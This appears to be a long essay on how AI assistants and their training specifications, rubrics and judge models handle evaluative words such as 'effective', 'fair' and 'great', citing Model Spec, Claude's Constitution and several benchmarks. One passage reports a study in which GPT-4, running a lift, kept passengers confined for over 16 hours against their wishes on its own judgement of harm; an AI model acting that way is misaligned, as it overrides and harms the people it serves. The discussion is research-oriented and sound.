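Higher stakes favour showing more than one standard. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to extend the training programme to the whole country, and a wrong guess does ten times as much harm. The average loss is then 100(1 − q) for a silent choice and 0.2 + 20(1 − q) for a stated assumption, while the loss from covering both standards is still 1. Stating one assumption now gives the lowest loss only if q is between 0.96 and 0.9975. An assistant that is 90% sure the minister cares about employment (q = 0.9) should state that assumption in the ordinary case, but here it should also report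 the effect on pay.

The choice changes again when the assistant acts on its own judgement. Suppose the manager tells it to invite the most qualified applicant to an interview and reject the others by email. If it explains afterwards that it went by experience, Ben has already been rejected. It can't follow both standards, because it can invite only one person. If acting on the wrong standard is a loss of 100, whether or not the assistant explains itself, the expected loss from acting without asking is 100(1 − q). Asking is a loss of 2, so the assistant should ask unless q is above 0.98. It could also ask by drafting both sets of emails and letting the manager choose.

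Whether the action can be undone matters most here. An assistant can sort the applications into folders labelled "strong" and "weak" and say how it did so, because the manager can move them back. But a reversible step like this can still lead to an irreversible one, because if the manager never opens the "weak" folder, the assistant has in effect rejected everyone in it.

Some of the harm also falls on people the assistant never asks. It may guess correctly that by "qualified" the manager means applicants who went to her university. The guess spares her a question but doesn't help the applicants who went elsewhere. The example includes only the effects on the user, so it can't justify applying her standard to other people.

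An assistant that works alone for hours cannot stop to ask about every evaluative word. If it assesses 50 job applications for a manager and asks her about each one, she has to answer 50 questions. Arunasalam and colleagues suggest that assistants should learn a user's values over time so they can ask less often. The assistant could ask once what the manager means by "qualified" and apply her answer to all 50 applications, but it should ask again when the job changes, since she may want different qualities in an engineer than in a receptionist.

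## Evaluative words in training specifications

A manager can tell an assistant what she means by "qualified", but most people who ask evaluative questions don't define their terms, so the assistant relies on what it learned in training. Some developers base part of that training on a *training specification*, a document that sets out how a model should behave. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses its specification to write training examples and rank possible responses. A single sentence in such a document can therefore affect a very large number of answers.

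Developers write training specifications in ordinary language. They have to decide how a model should answer when a user asks whether a programme was effective, and they need words like "helpful" and "fair" to explain what they want.

### Facts, tastes and morals

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, varies its guidance by the kind of question. For factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should emphasise the position with the strongest scientific support. For matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference. For moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally explain the relevant laws, norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should say clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong.

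Separate rules for factual and moral questions work when a question is purely one or the other, but thick and standard-relative words often produce questions that are neither. "Was the job-training programme effective?" sounds factual, so a model may find a good trial showing that employment rose by four percentage points and answer yes. That answer follows the rule for factual questions, but it judges the programme by employment rather than pay without telling the user. If a model treats "Was the joke about the stammer cruel?" as a moral question, it may withhold a verdict and also omit relevant facts, such as whether the speaker could have foreseen his colleague's distress.

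OpenAI's examples are more useful here than its categories. In one, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The approved answer is that adoption can save a life and often costs less, that a breeder offers more predictable traits, and that the choice depends on the user's needs. OpenAI rejects an answer that calls adoption "often considered the better choice" because its moralising tone might alienate people with valid reasons for using a breeder. The approved answer compares the options by several standards, an approach that would also suit "effective". But a model would have to generalise from "better", which is obviously evaluative, to "effective", which sounds factual.

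Another example distinguishes "effective" from "good". A user wants an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer lists things Stalin did that might count as effective, starting with industrialisation, but adds that they were "not necessarily 'good' in a moral sense" and mentions the millions of deaths his regime caused. The distinction is sensible, since a ruler can be both effective and terrible. But policies can only be judged effective relative to a goal, and Stalin's were effective at building steel mills but disastrous at feeding people.

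OpenAI also forbids models to steer users towards an agenda by selective emphasis or by omitting viewpoints. It treats deliberately withholding information as lying by omission if the information would materially change a user's understanding. The standard a model used to apply an evaluative word can be such information. However, a model that never considered a relevant standard, such as pay, has not deliberately withheld it, so the rule against lying may not cover the most common cases of unstated standards.

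### Anthropic, Microsoft and the US government

Anthropic relies more on its model's judgement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Claude had struggled to apply the company's earlier guidelines to new situations. *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a detailed description of the values and behaviour Anthropic wants. It keeps some fixed prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make biological weapons, but it mostly gives reasons, and Anthropic expects Claude to work out what follows from them.

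Askell and colleagues want Claude, by default, to give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. They add that this does not justify false balance when the evidence is clear. Their honesty rules cover only sincere assertions, so Claude can explain what a religious teaching means to believers without endorsing it, as long as the context makes the framework clear. Claude can therefore say whether a cartoon is blasphemous under church law. This approach does not help much with "effective", because a user who is told that a programme was effective usually cannot tell from the context that it was judged by its effect on employment.

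Askell and colleagues use "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever these words ordinarily mean, and leave open which theory of ethics is correct. A model trained on their document therefore has to rely on what it has learned from other text about how people use the words.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, reports that the draft focuses on human control and will guide the development of models from 2027. Even a model that obeys every instruction has to decide which standard to use for a word like "effective" when nobody has specified one.

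In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This exception favours models that are open about the standards they apply. But somebody has to decide which judgements are ideological. The order's example is diversity, equity and inclusion, and supporters of those policies could object that choosing this example was itself partisan.

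Suppose a user asks, "Was Napoleon a great ruler?" Napoleon gave France a civil code that long outlasted him, restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, and fought wars in which millions died. A model that follows OpenAI's rules would probably describe the main views of him, say plainly that restoring slavery was wrong, and give no overall verdict. Claude might answer similarly, but it could also choose to give a view if the user wanted one, because Napoleon is not a divisive political issue for most users. The executive order seems to allow either answer, as long as any ideological judgement is visible. Neither company's rules nor the order specifies how to weigh the civil code against the deaths.

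### "Helpful", "harmful", "objective" and "fair"

Developers face the same problem with words in their own rules, such as "harm". In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. A previous passenger had mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple now wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them in. It recognised that imprisonment could count as harm but judged the danger outside to be worse. After 16 hours, when one passenger was crying, it still refused to open the doors, and it released them only later. A list of types of harm would not have solved this, because GPT-4 had already identified both harms and had to weigh them.

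Whether an answer is "helpful" depends on what the assistant is trying to help with. OpenAI rejects telling a user that their relationship is over, because that makes a big life decision for them. It prefers an answer that helps the user think about when their feelings changed. By that standard, being helpful includes protecting the user's independence, though someone who wanted a blunt opinion might find this answer less helpful.

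On sensitive topics that call for an objective stance, OpenAI tells models to avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing a source. But its approved answer about taxing the wealthy says that governments can improve people's lives by allocating the money "effectively". Whether an allocation is effective depends on the goal, just as it does with job training. Such words are hard to avoid even when writing an example meant to be neutral.

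OpenAI partly explains what it means by describing views fairly. A model should divide its attention among them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support", which rules out giving every view equal space. But if 70% of people hold a view that only a tenth of the relevant studies support, dividing space by acceptance gives a very different result from dividing it by evidence, and the model has to decide how much each matters. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) uses "fair" differently when it calls for AI to be "fair, safe, and freely available". There the word seems to concern who benefits from AI.

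Revell reports that Microsoft's draft aims for people to keep "meaningful control". If so, the draft has a similar difficulty. An employee who approves 500 of a model's actions an hour without reading them has control in one sense, but few people would call it meaningful.

### How often judge models disagree about a rule

These ambiguities affect training. In a method called Constitutional AI, a *judge model* compares responses using written principles, and its preferences help train another model. If two judge models interpret a principle differently, the same text will produce different behaviour.

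He and colleagues measured how often this might happen. They reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as commands beginning "Your response must". They then had five open models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3) judge, yes or no, whether the chatbot's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule.

The researchers measured disagreement with Shannon entropy. If p is the share of judges who say yes, the entropy is

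H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

H is 0 when all five judges agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two. A rule's score is the average of H over all the conversations.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. The judges disagreed most often, in 94% of conversations, on the rule requiring a response to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. They disagreed in only 24% on the rule about opposing torture, slavery and cruelty.

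Judges can disagree about a rule on equality because they disagree about whether it applies, so greater disagreement over that rule does not show that "equality" is a vaguer word than "cruelty". Suppose a user asks for help with a spreadsheet and the reply never mentions equality. One judge may say that the reply fails to clearly recognise the right to equality, while another says that it does nothing wrong, even if both have the same views about equality. He et al. point out that Constitutional AI has no explicit step for checking whether a rule applies. Anthropic's original wording asked which of two responses was better, so turning the rules into absolute commands may also have added some disagreement.

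### How far guidance helps

American judges use established maxims to interpret statutes, and He and colleagues adapted 12 of these for the judge models. In "narrow" guidance, they told the models to keep to the ordinary meaning of a rule's words, and in "broad" guidance, to serve the rule's purpose. In another kind, they told the models to treat any list in a rule as complete. The researchers tested the guidance only on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations.

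| The response must… | Disagreement without guidance | With the best of the 12 kinds | With the worst of the 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

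The best guidance reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third, which is useful, but most of the disagreement remained. No single kind of guidance was best for every rule, so a developer would have to test each rule separately. Some guidance also created disagreement in cases where the judges had agreed. For the rule about humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 kinds added more disagreement per conversation where the judges had been unanimous than they removed where the judges had been split.

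Without the guidance, all five models still tended to follow the broad reading overall when the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, though most followed the narrow one for a few rules.

Changing the rules had a larger effect. In a second experiment, He and colleagues used one judge model with all 12 kinds of guidance and had a smaller model rewrite five rules so that the verdicts would match. The smaller model changed one rule from "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty to "must not promote or condone" them, and average disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Most of the disagreement was probably about whether a reply has to say anything against cruelty. It cannot have been about what cruelty is, because both versions contain the word.

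Most of the seven people who compared the two versions of the rule thought the new one kept most of the original meaning. But the new rule is clearer partly because it requires less. An assistant that explains how a slave market worked without condemning it arguably breaks the original rule but not the new one.

One of the automatic rewrites turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a reply contains a song, but a song has nothing to do with the rule's purpose. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements do not guarantee that a rule does what its author intended.

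### Disagreements worth keeping

The case for consistency is that a rule gives a developer little control if nobody can predict how a judge model will interpret it. He et al. accept that lawmakers sometimes have good reasons to leave a law vague, since vague wording can help people with different aims agree on a text and can leave room for situations nobody foresaw. But courts publish their reasons and higher courts can correct them, while AI training has no comparable safeguards. He et al. therefore think ambiguity is riskier in a constitution for AI than in a law.

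This is a good argument against accidental ambiguity, such as doubt about whether a rule applies to spreadsheets. It is weaker when the judges disagree about values. Suppose a rule requires a model to give fair hiring advice. Three judge models grade answers as if fairness means treating every applicant identically, and two grade as if it can include extra help for underrepresented groups. A developer could reduce the entropy to zero by adding guidance that makes all five agree. This would register only as an improvement in the score, even though the developer would have chosen one view of fairness for every user.

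When models agree on what a word means, people can also fail to notice that a choice was made. Five models trained on similar text may all interpret "fair" the same way, even though many people would object to that interpretation.

A developer could find out more by asking each judge for its reasons and sorting the disagreements by cause. Clearer wording will fix a dispute about when a rule applies. If the dispute is about values, the developer can choose a side and say so, or write a rule that leaves the choice to the user, such as one that requires the model to name its standard for "effective". Judges can still agree that a response mentioned both jobs and pay even if they disagree about which matters more.

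### Definitions, decided cases and judgement

A developer who wants a model to use "cruel" well could define the word, collect examples of remarks that are and are not cruel, or tell the model to use the word as a thoughtful person would.

The public can easily inspect and criticise a definition. However, Caputo (2026) explains in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought general rules have a clear core of meaning and a vague fringe, where most cases that reach court fall. The words "without good reason" in a definition of cruelty also have a vague fringe, and defining them would take further general words.

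Decided cases can show how a word applies without defining it. Caputo describes a project at the University of Washington that began with legal questions from an online forum. Experts discussed how an AI should respond and which features of a case mattered, such as where the user lived and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then wrote new versions of each case that varied those features, and members of the public judged the responses.

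A learner may still draw the wrong lesson from a case. In an example of Hart's, a father takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from this alone whether he should copy the use of the left hand or the speed of the movement. Caputo makes the same point and cites the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who notes that any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others. Caputo also objects to having experts choose which features matter, because this excludes readings that other groups might prefer.

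The third method relies on what the model has already learned. Caputo discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on a single general principle, roughly that it should do what is good for humanity. This model detected harmfulness better than one trained on people's ratings, but more specific principles gave the researchers better control over particular behaviours. The researchers also warned that the model has to interpret "good for humanity", and that its interpretation will probably vary with language, culture and era.

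In the dispute over thick concepts, separabilists and inseparabilists both expect a purely factual checklist to fail for a word like "cruel", but they disagree about which alternatives should work.

| Method | What separability predicts | What inseparability predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | It can work if it contains a thin judgement, such as "without good reason", that the model makes separately | It will fail on some new cases unless the model already understands the word |
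| Decided cases | A list of factual features and thin judgements should capture most of what the cases teach | The cases may have nothing in common except their evaluative point, so such a list will leave something out |
| Judgement | It can work, and the model should be able to set out its reasoning in separate steps | It can work even when nobody can divide the judgement into steps |

An example in Caputo's essay shows why inseparabilists doubt that factual features are enough. Some people take off a head covering to pray, and others put one on. A model that used only head coverings would classify the two practices as contradictory, while one that also had the concept of piety would classify both as possible expressions of it. A separabilist could reply that both practices share an intention to show respect to God, which the model can describe without calling anybody pious.

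The evidence does not show which prediction is correct. The good result from a single general principle fits the inseparabilist view of judgement, but a separabilist can say that the model learned the parts of "good for humanity" from its training text. He et al. changed how judges interpreted rules but did not compare definitions with examples.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, tested specifications on a larger scale by giving 12 leading models questions that forced a choice between two legitimate values. It found more than 70,000 cases in which the models behaved very differently. Large differences tended to reveal problems in the specifications, including principles that were contradictory or ambiguous. This method is good for finding weak clauses, but it does not show whether a definition or a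 set of cases would fix them.

Researchers could test this directly by training three copies of one model, the first on a definition of "cruel", the second on 100 decided cases and the third on only the instruction to avoid cruelty. They would then compare the copies on new cases that people had already judged, including some that look like the 100 but deserve a different verdict. They could also train a fourth copy on the same 100 cases with a list of the features that mattered in each. If the fourth copy did no better than the second, that would be some evidence for the inseparabilists.

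Caputo recommends combining principles with cases. People would choose a principle such as fairness, and a language model would generate difficult cases for them to decide. When people who began from different principles reached the same verdict, developers could treat that case as settled without needing anyone to agree on a definition. Caputo offers no experiments and says researchers still need to find out which combinations work. But the proposal is attractive whichever side is right about thick concepts, because the cases can correct a bad definition and the principles help a model identify what the cases have in common. OpenAI already does something similar when it pairs many of its rules with examples of approved and rejected answers.

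### A clause for "effective" and "great"

A developer could add something like this to a specification:

If a verdict such as "effective" or "successful" would change under another reasonable goal or measure, a language model should name the one it used and give the result under the main alternative. If every reasonable standard gives the same verdict, the model should give it without qualification. If someone asks whether a person was "great", the model should describe the person's main achievements and harms and explain how the verdict depends on the weight given to each. It may give its own verdict, with reasons, if the user wants one. It should apply the same standards to people on all sides.

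The clause tells the model what to disclose but does not define either word. Judge models can check whether a response makes those disclosures more easily than whether its verdict is correct. Applying the clause by hand to three prompts shows where it works and where it needs revision.

The first prompt is "Was the job-training programme effective?" The assistant can reply that the programme raised employment by four percentage points but left pay unchanged. This takes one sentence, and the assistant does not have to ask a clarifying question first. If the user had asked whether last night's backup was successful, the assistant could just say yes.

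The second is "Was Napoleon a great ruler? Answer in one word." The assistant cannot describe achievements and harms in one word, so the clause conflicts with the user's instruction. "Yes" or "no" would hide that the answer depends on how one weighs the civil code against slavery and the wars. "Disputed" is accurate and obeys the instruction, though it will disappoint a user who wanted a verdict. If the user then asks what the assistant thinks, it can say it would not call Napoleon great, because it gives more weight to the deaths and the return of slavery than to the code. The developer should add that even a short answer must signal that a verdict depends on the standard.

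The third is "Was Soviet collectivisation effective?" From 1929 Stalin's government forced millions of peasants onto collective farms. This helped the state take more grain from the countryside, but farm output fell, and the policy was a major cause of a famine that killed millions. An assistant could follow the clause exactly by saying that collectivisation was effective at securing grain for the state and ineffective at raising production. Both statements are true, but the answer leaves out the famine.

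The clause therefore needs another sentence: "If what you are assessing caused grave harm, say so, even if the user's standard does not include it." "Grave" is an evaluative word too, but a definition such as "more than 1,000 deaths" would miss torture and mass imprisonment. Decided cases would work better than a definition. The developer could attach the famine as a case where the assistant must mention the harm, and a training programme that made a few participants late for dinner as one where it need not. A programme whose participants took jobs from other applicants would fall between the two, and the model would have to use its judgement.

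## Scoring outputs when the criteria are evaluative

A developer can apply a clause about "effective" to three prompts by hand, but a new model gives many thousands of answers in testing, so developers score most of them automatically. They write a *rubric*, a list of criteria such as "helpful" or "balanced", and have a judge model mark each answer against it. The marks help developers decide whether a new model is better than the last one, and during training the marks can determine which answers the model learns to give. Since "helpful" and "balanced" are evaluative words, anyone who turns them into marks has to choose a standard.

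### From a word to a number

Social scientists have been measuring disputed concepts such as democracy and ideology for more than fifty years. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt one of their frameworks to AI. It has four levels:

- The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word.
- The *systematized concept* is an explicit definition that connects the word to things people can observe.
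- The *measurement instruments* are the tools for applying the definition, such as instructions for raters, a prompt for a judge model and a rule for combining marks.
- The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

The main example is text that demeans social groups. A developer who wants to know how much of it a model produces must first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. She must also define "demeaning". Because the concept is too abstract to count directly, she lists patterns readers can recognise, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. Then she decides who will count the patterns, writes instructions for them and adds up the results. If her list leaves out common slurs, more careful counting won't help, because the fault is in the definition.

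A developer who scores answers for balance makes similar choices, and people could object to any of them.

| Step | What the developer might decide | Who might object |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a meaning | A balanced answer presents the main views | Someone who thinks balance means following the evidence |
| Define it | The answer mentions at least two views that informed people hold | Someone whose view the developer considers uninformed |
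| Build the instrument | A judge model gives one mark for each view, up to three | Someone whose view gets a sentence while another gets three paragraphs |
| Apply it | The model answers 500 questions about American politics | A user in Kenya |
| Combine the marks | Every answer counts equally | Someone who thinks a one-sided answer about an election does more harm than one about parking |

Two developers could both report that 80% of their model's answers are balanced and mean different things by "balanced". Wallach and colleagues recommend separating arguments about the definition from arguments about the instrument used to measure it, so that people without technical training can take part. Someone who attended a job-training programme is unlikely to have a view about a judge model's prompt, but may well think that a balanced account of the programme should mention what happened to people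 who dropped out. Writing a definition down does not make it neutral or precise. A definition of "balanced" might use the word "informed", for example, which is also evaluative, and judge models often disagree about such wording, as He and colleagues found with constitutional rules.

### Why preference ratings can favour one confident reading

Developers also train models on preferences, by showing raters two answers and asking which is better. Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about the programme that raised employment but not pay. Answer A is "Yes, it was effective." Answer B is "It raised employment by four points but left pay unchanged." Sixty raters think training programmes are for getting people into jobs, and they prefer A because it is shorter and matches their view. The other 40 care about pay and prefer B. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the data will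 label A as better and omit the 40 raters' disagreement. A model trained on many such comparisons will learn to use the most popular standard without saying which standard it is using.

A vote also doesn't measure how much each answer helps or harms people. In the earlier comparison of five forms of answer, the harm to a user was 10 if a silent choice was wrong, and always 1 if the answer covered both standards. If users are divided like the raters, the average harm is 4 from A and 1 from B, so B is better for users as a group even though A wins the vote.

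### When more than one rating is defensible

Many rating tasks have no single correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when developers ignore this. Developers usually check a judge model by comparing its ratings with people's. They ask each person for one rating, a method called *forced choice*, and treat the most common rating as correct. The alternative is to ask each person for a *response set*, meaning every rating they consider reasonable.

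Suppose 100 people rate a post that calls all landlords parasites. Thirty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 40 think either is. If everyone has to pick one, the share who choose "toxic" could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on what those 40 pick. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an earlier version of the paper, proves that even when raters make no mistakes, response sets (the answers each rater considers reasonable) can't be recovered from forced choices unless the options cover every possible opinion. In this case, adding "either is reasonable" as a third option would be enough.

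Forced choice can also make a good judge model look bad. Suppose judge A rates the same posts as doubtful that people do. When forced to choose, people rate these posts "not toxic" but A rates them "toxic". Judge B treats none of these posts as doubtful and rates them all "not toxic". B will match people's ratings more often, but A would be more useful to a platform that wants to send doubtful posts to a moderator.

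Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected using forced choice performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an example from the paper's code repository, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

The earlier version shows how much can depend on information that nobody collected. It used online comments for which the available ratings combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". If a fifth of the people who gave that combined rating would also have accepted "toxic", the judge selected by the usual method matched people's decisions on 68% of comments. If two fifths would have, that judge matched them on only 42%, while a judge the usual method had rejected matched them on every comment.

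Response sets also make the evaluator's own standard explicit, because the evaluator must choose a threshold that the share of people who included "toxic" in their sets has to exceed for a post to count as toxic. The post about landlords reaches 70%, so it counts as toxic with a threshold of 50% but not 80%. Evaluators don't need to collect sets for every item, since about 100 items rated both ways are enough to estimate the rest reasonably well. But response sets don't record why people find a rating reasonable. Some of the 40 may doubt whether landlords are the kind of group the rule protects, and others may doubt whether the writer was serious.

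### Telling the judge what the user wants

Giving the judge more information about the user can reduce this uncertainty. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 questions from five collections used to test language models. They classed about 19% as subjective, including "Who is the greatest philosopher from the 20th century?", and about 18% as missing essential information. A judge comparing answers to such a question must guess what the user wants.

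The researchers had models write follow-up questions and answers for 1,881 of the questions. For "Is coffee good for you?", the added context might be that the user has high blood pressure. They then compared three pairs of models in three conditions: nobody saw the context, only the raters saw it, or the answering models saw it too. These are the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, leaving out ties:

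| Who saw the context | People's choices (GPT-4o / Gemini) | Judge models' choices (GPT-4o / Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% / 49% | 39% / 53% |
| Only the raters | 41% / 51% | 54% / 46% |
| Raters and answering models | 53% / 33% | 68% / 32% |

Judge models changed their verdicts about the same answers once they had the context, but people did not. People preferred GPT-4o only when it had also seen the context and could adapt its answers. This suggests that GPT-4o was better at using the context, not that people had misjudged the original answers. People's preferences reversed in the same way for one of the other two model pairs. Each human comparison used only 100 questions, and all these models are now old, but the problem does not depend on which models are used.

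The context also cut the share of comparisons that judge models called a tie from 8% to less than 1%, while people still called 9% to 14% of them a tie. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that judge models check each stated preference in turn and so exaggerate small differences. A developer who saw only the judge models' scores might think one model was clearly better when people could hardly tell the two apart.

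With context, raters gave better reasons, relying less on style, tone and length and more on whether the answer was relevant and correct. That supports naming the user's standard whenever a test is meant to measure how well a model meets it. But naming the standard doesn't help developers find out what a model does when the user hasn't named one, which is when silent choices happen.

### Testing for even-handedness

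Developers have tried harder to measure neutrality on politics than on any other subject. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), points out that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate opinions are political positions too. Developers therefore have to measure something else.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A judge model checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, and that strongly worded liberal questions led to more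 biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones.

OpenAI's rubric for political bias depends on contested words. An answer is one-sided only if it omits a perspective where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and a refusal is a fault only if it lacks a "valid justification". Somebody has to decide whether the view that a country should have no border controls is legitimate before the judge can penalise an answer for omitting it. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Either those answers are slightly biased or the rubric penalises things that are acceptable, so a score of 0.1 is hard to interpret without the reference answers' score for comparison. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers show signs of political bias, but that estimate uses the same rubric, and most conversations have nothing to do with politics.

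Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests for even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for a policy and another to argue against it. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, assigns a probability to the two responses being similarly helpful rather than one being better, and a pair counts as even-handed if that probability is above one half. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

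"Similarly helpful" is also open to interpretation. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the GPT-5 judge sometimes passed pairs in which one response only remarked that the issue was complex, or in which one side got a noticeably more persuasive essay. The Claude judge failed those pairs. Both judges had the same instructions but seem to have weighted substance and presentation differently.

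They still agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. That sounds reassuring, but most pairs were even-handed, so two judges who nearly always answered "similarly helpful" would agree most of the time anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* reports a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as judges. Since the two agreed 92% of the time, this implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. Even a high kappa would not show that the judges had the right standard.

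Treating both sides alike can be a fault when the evidence strongly favours one of them. The rubric compares the strength of the evidence in each response, so a model might score well by making a claim that nearly every study contradicts look as well supported as its opposite. The test can also miss cases where a model chooses a standard without saying so. For example, an assistant could judge both parties' job programmes by employment, never mention pay, and still count as even-handed.

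### Counting the views an answer covers

A more direct way to look for missing standards is to count how many reasonable views an answer mentions. Anthropic's test includes a similar measure, the share of responses that acknowledge opposing perspectives, which was 46% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 35% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic interprets a higher figure as more frequent consideration of counterarguments. But a model could also raise its figure by becoming vaguer. The judge rates responses from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, a response so hedged that its position is hard to make out, and ratings of 4 or 5 raise the figure.

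A coverage benchmark could avoid this by listing the views on each question in advance. An answer that mentions k of the n listed views has a coverage of k/n. Suppose 60% of people judge a country's success mainly by wealth, 30% by health and 10% by freedom. An answer that mentions only wealth has a coverage of 1/3, but it includes the view of 60% of people. If the evaluator divides health into long life and good medical care, coverage falls to 1/4 although the answer hasn't changed.

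Wright and colleagues measure how varied a model's claims are. This requires no list of views, but it cannot show whether the claims reflect different standards. Checking answers against a list can show this, but someone has to decide which views to include. Both methods also reward long answers. A benchmark that contains only contested questions will make models look better the more they qualify everything, even though a user who asks whether last night's backup was successful does not want three perspectives.

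### When experts only partly agree

Scores are also hard to interpret when experts disagree about the right answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers which of two research proposals was better, and tested whether models chose the same one. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they were strongly confident about. On the resulting 92 pairs, estimated human agreement was 77%, and the best model, Fable 5, scored 60%.

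With only 92 pairs, small differences in score could easily be due to chance. Someone who tossed a coin for each pair would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so even Fable 5's result is at the edge of what guessing would usually produce. A score well below 40% would mean that the model could tell the proposals apart but tended to choose the ones experts rejected, perhaps because it gave more weight to ambition and less to feasibility than they did.

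Whether 77% is a ceiling on a model's score depends on why the experts disagreed. Perhaps they all agreed on 54% of the pairs and were in effect guessing on the rest, since 0.54 + 0.46/2 = 0.77. A model that had learned everything they agreed on would then score about 77%, and anything higher would be luck. Or perhaps about 77% of them shared a standard, such as how soon a project would produce results, and the others cared more about originality. If the labels followed the majority, a model could then score close to 100% by adopting the majority's standard. It would predict the majority well, but wouldn't necessarily judge research better than the experts in the minority.

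Discussion and confidence filtering reduce careless errors, but they can hide differences in standards. Researchers may adopt a colleague's priorities during the discussion, and the filter is more likely to remove pairs that people feel torn about. Agreement about ordinary proposals is therefore probably below 77%. A reader of the *TASTE* forum post also doubted that the raters had the resources to form a considered opinion.

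Other benchmarks use different standards for good research. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu et al., 2026) uses conference reviewers' ratings of how sound the methods were in 1,099 machine-learning proposals. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gains citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed measure. *IdeaTaste* (2026) scores models' proposals by how closely they match what researchers in the same field published the following year. A fashionable project with weak methods could do well on *TastyBench* and *IdeaTaste* but badly on *SoundnessBench*. An original idea that nobody else pursued would do badly on *IdeaTaste* however good it was. However, the expert reviewers in *IdeaTaste* also gave their lowest ratings to the proposals that matched no human paper.

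A better experiment would ask experts to choose by a named standard, such as which proposal is more likely to give a clear result within six months. If agreement rose well above 77%, much of the original disagreement was probably about standards. If it didn't, the experts were probably disagreeing about the facts or guessing. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) proposes a similar test for models, which would judge the same pair with no stated condition, with a correct one, and with a misleading one.

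### A test for silent choices of standard

Developers could use the same idea to test for silent choices. Each case in the test would describe a situation, including all the relevant facts, so that a model could not fail through ignorance. The model would then answer several kinds of question:

- *Open questions*, where reasonable standards give different verdicts.
- *Controls*, where there is only one reasonable standard or all of them give the same verdict.
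- *Named-standard questions*, which repeat an open question but state the goal and the cut-off.
- *Loaded questions*, which repeat an open question in wording that favours one side.

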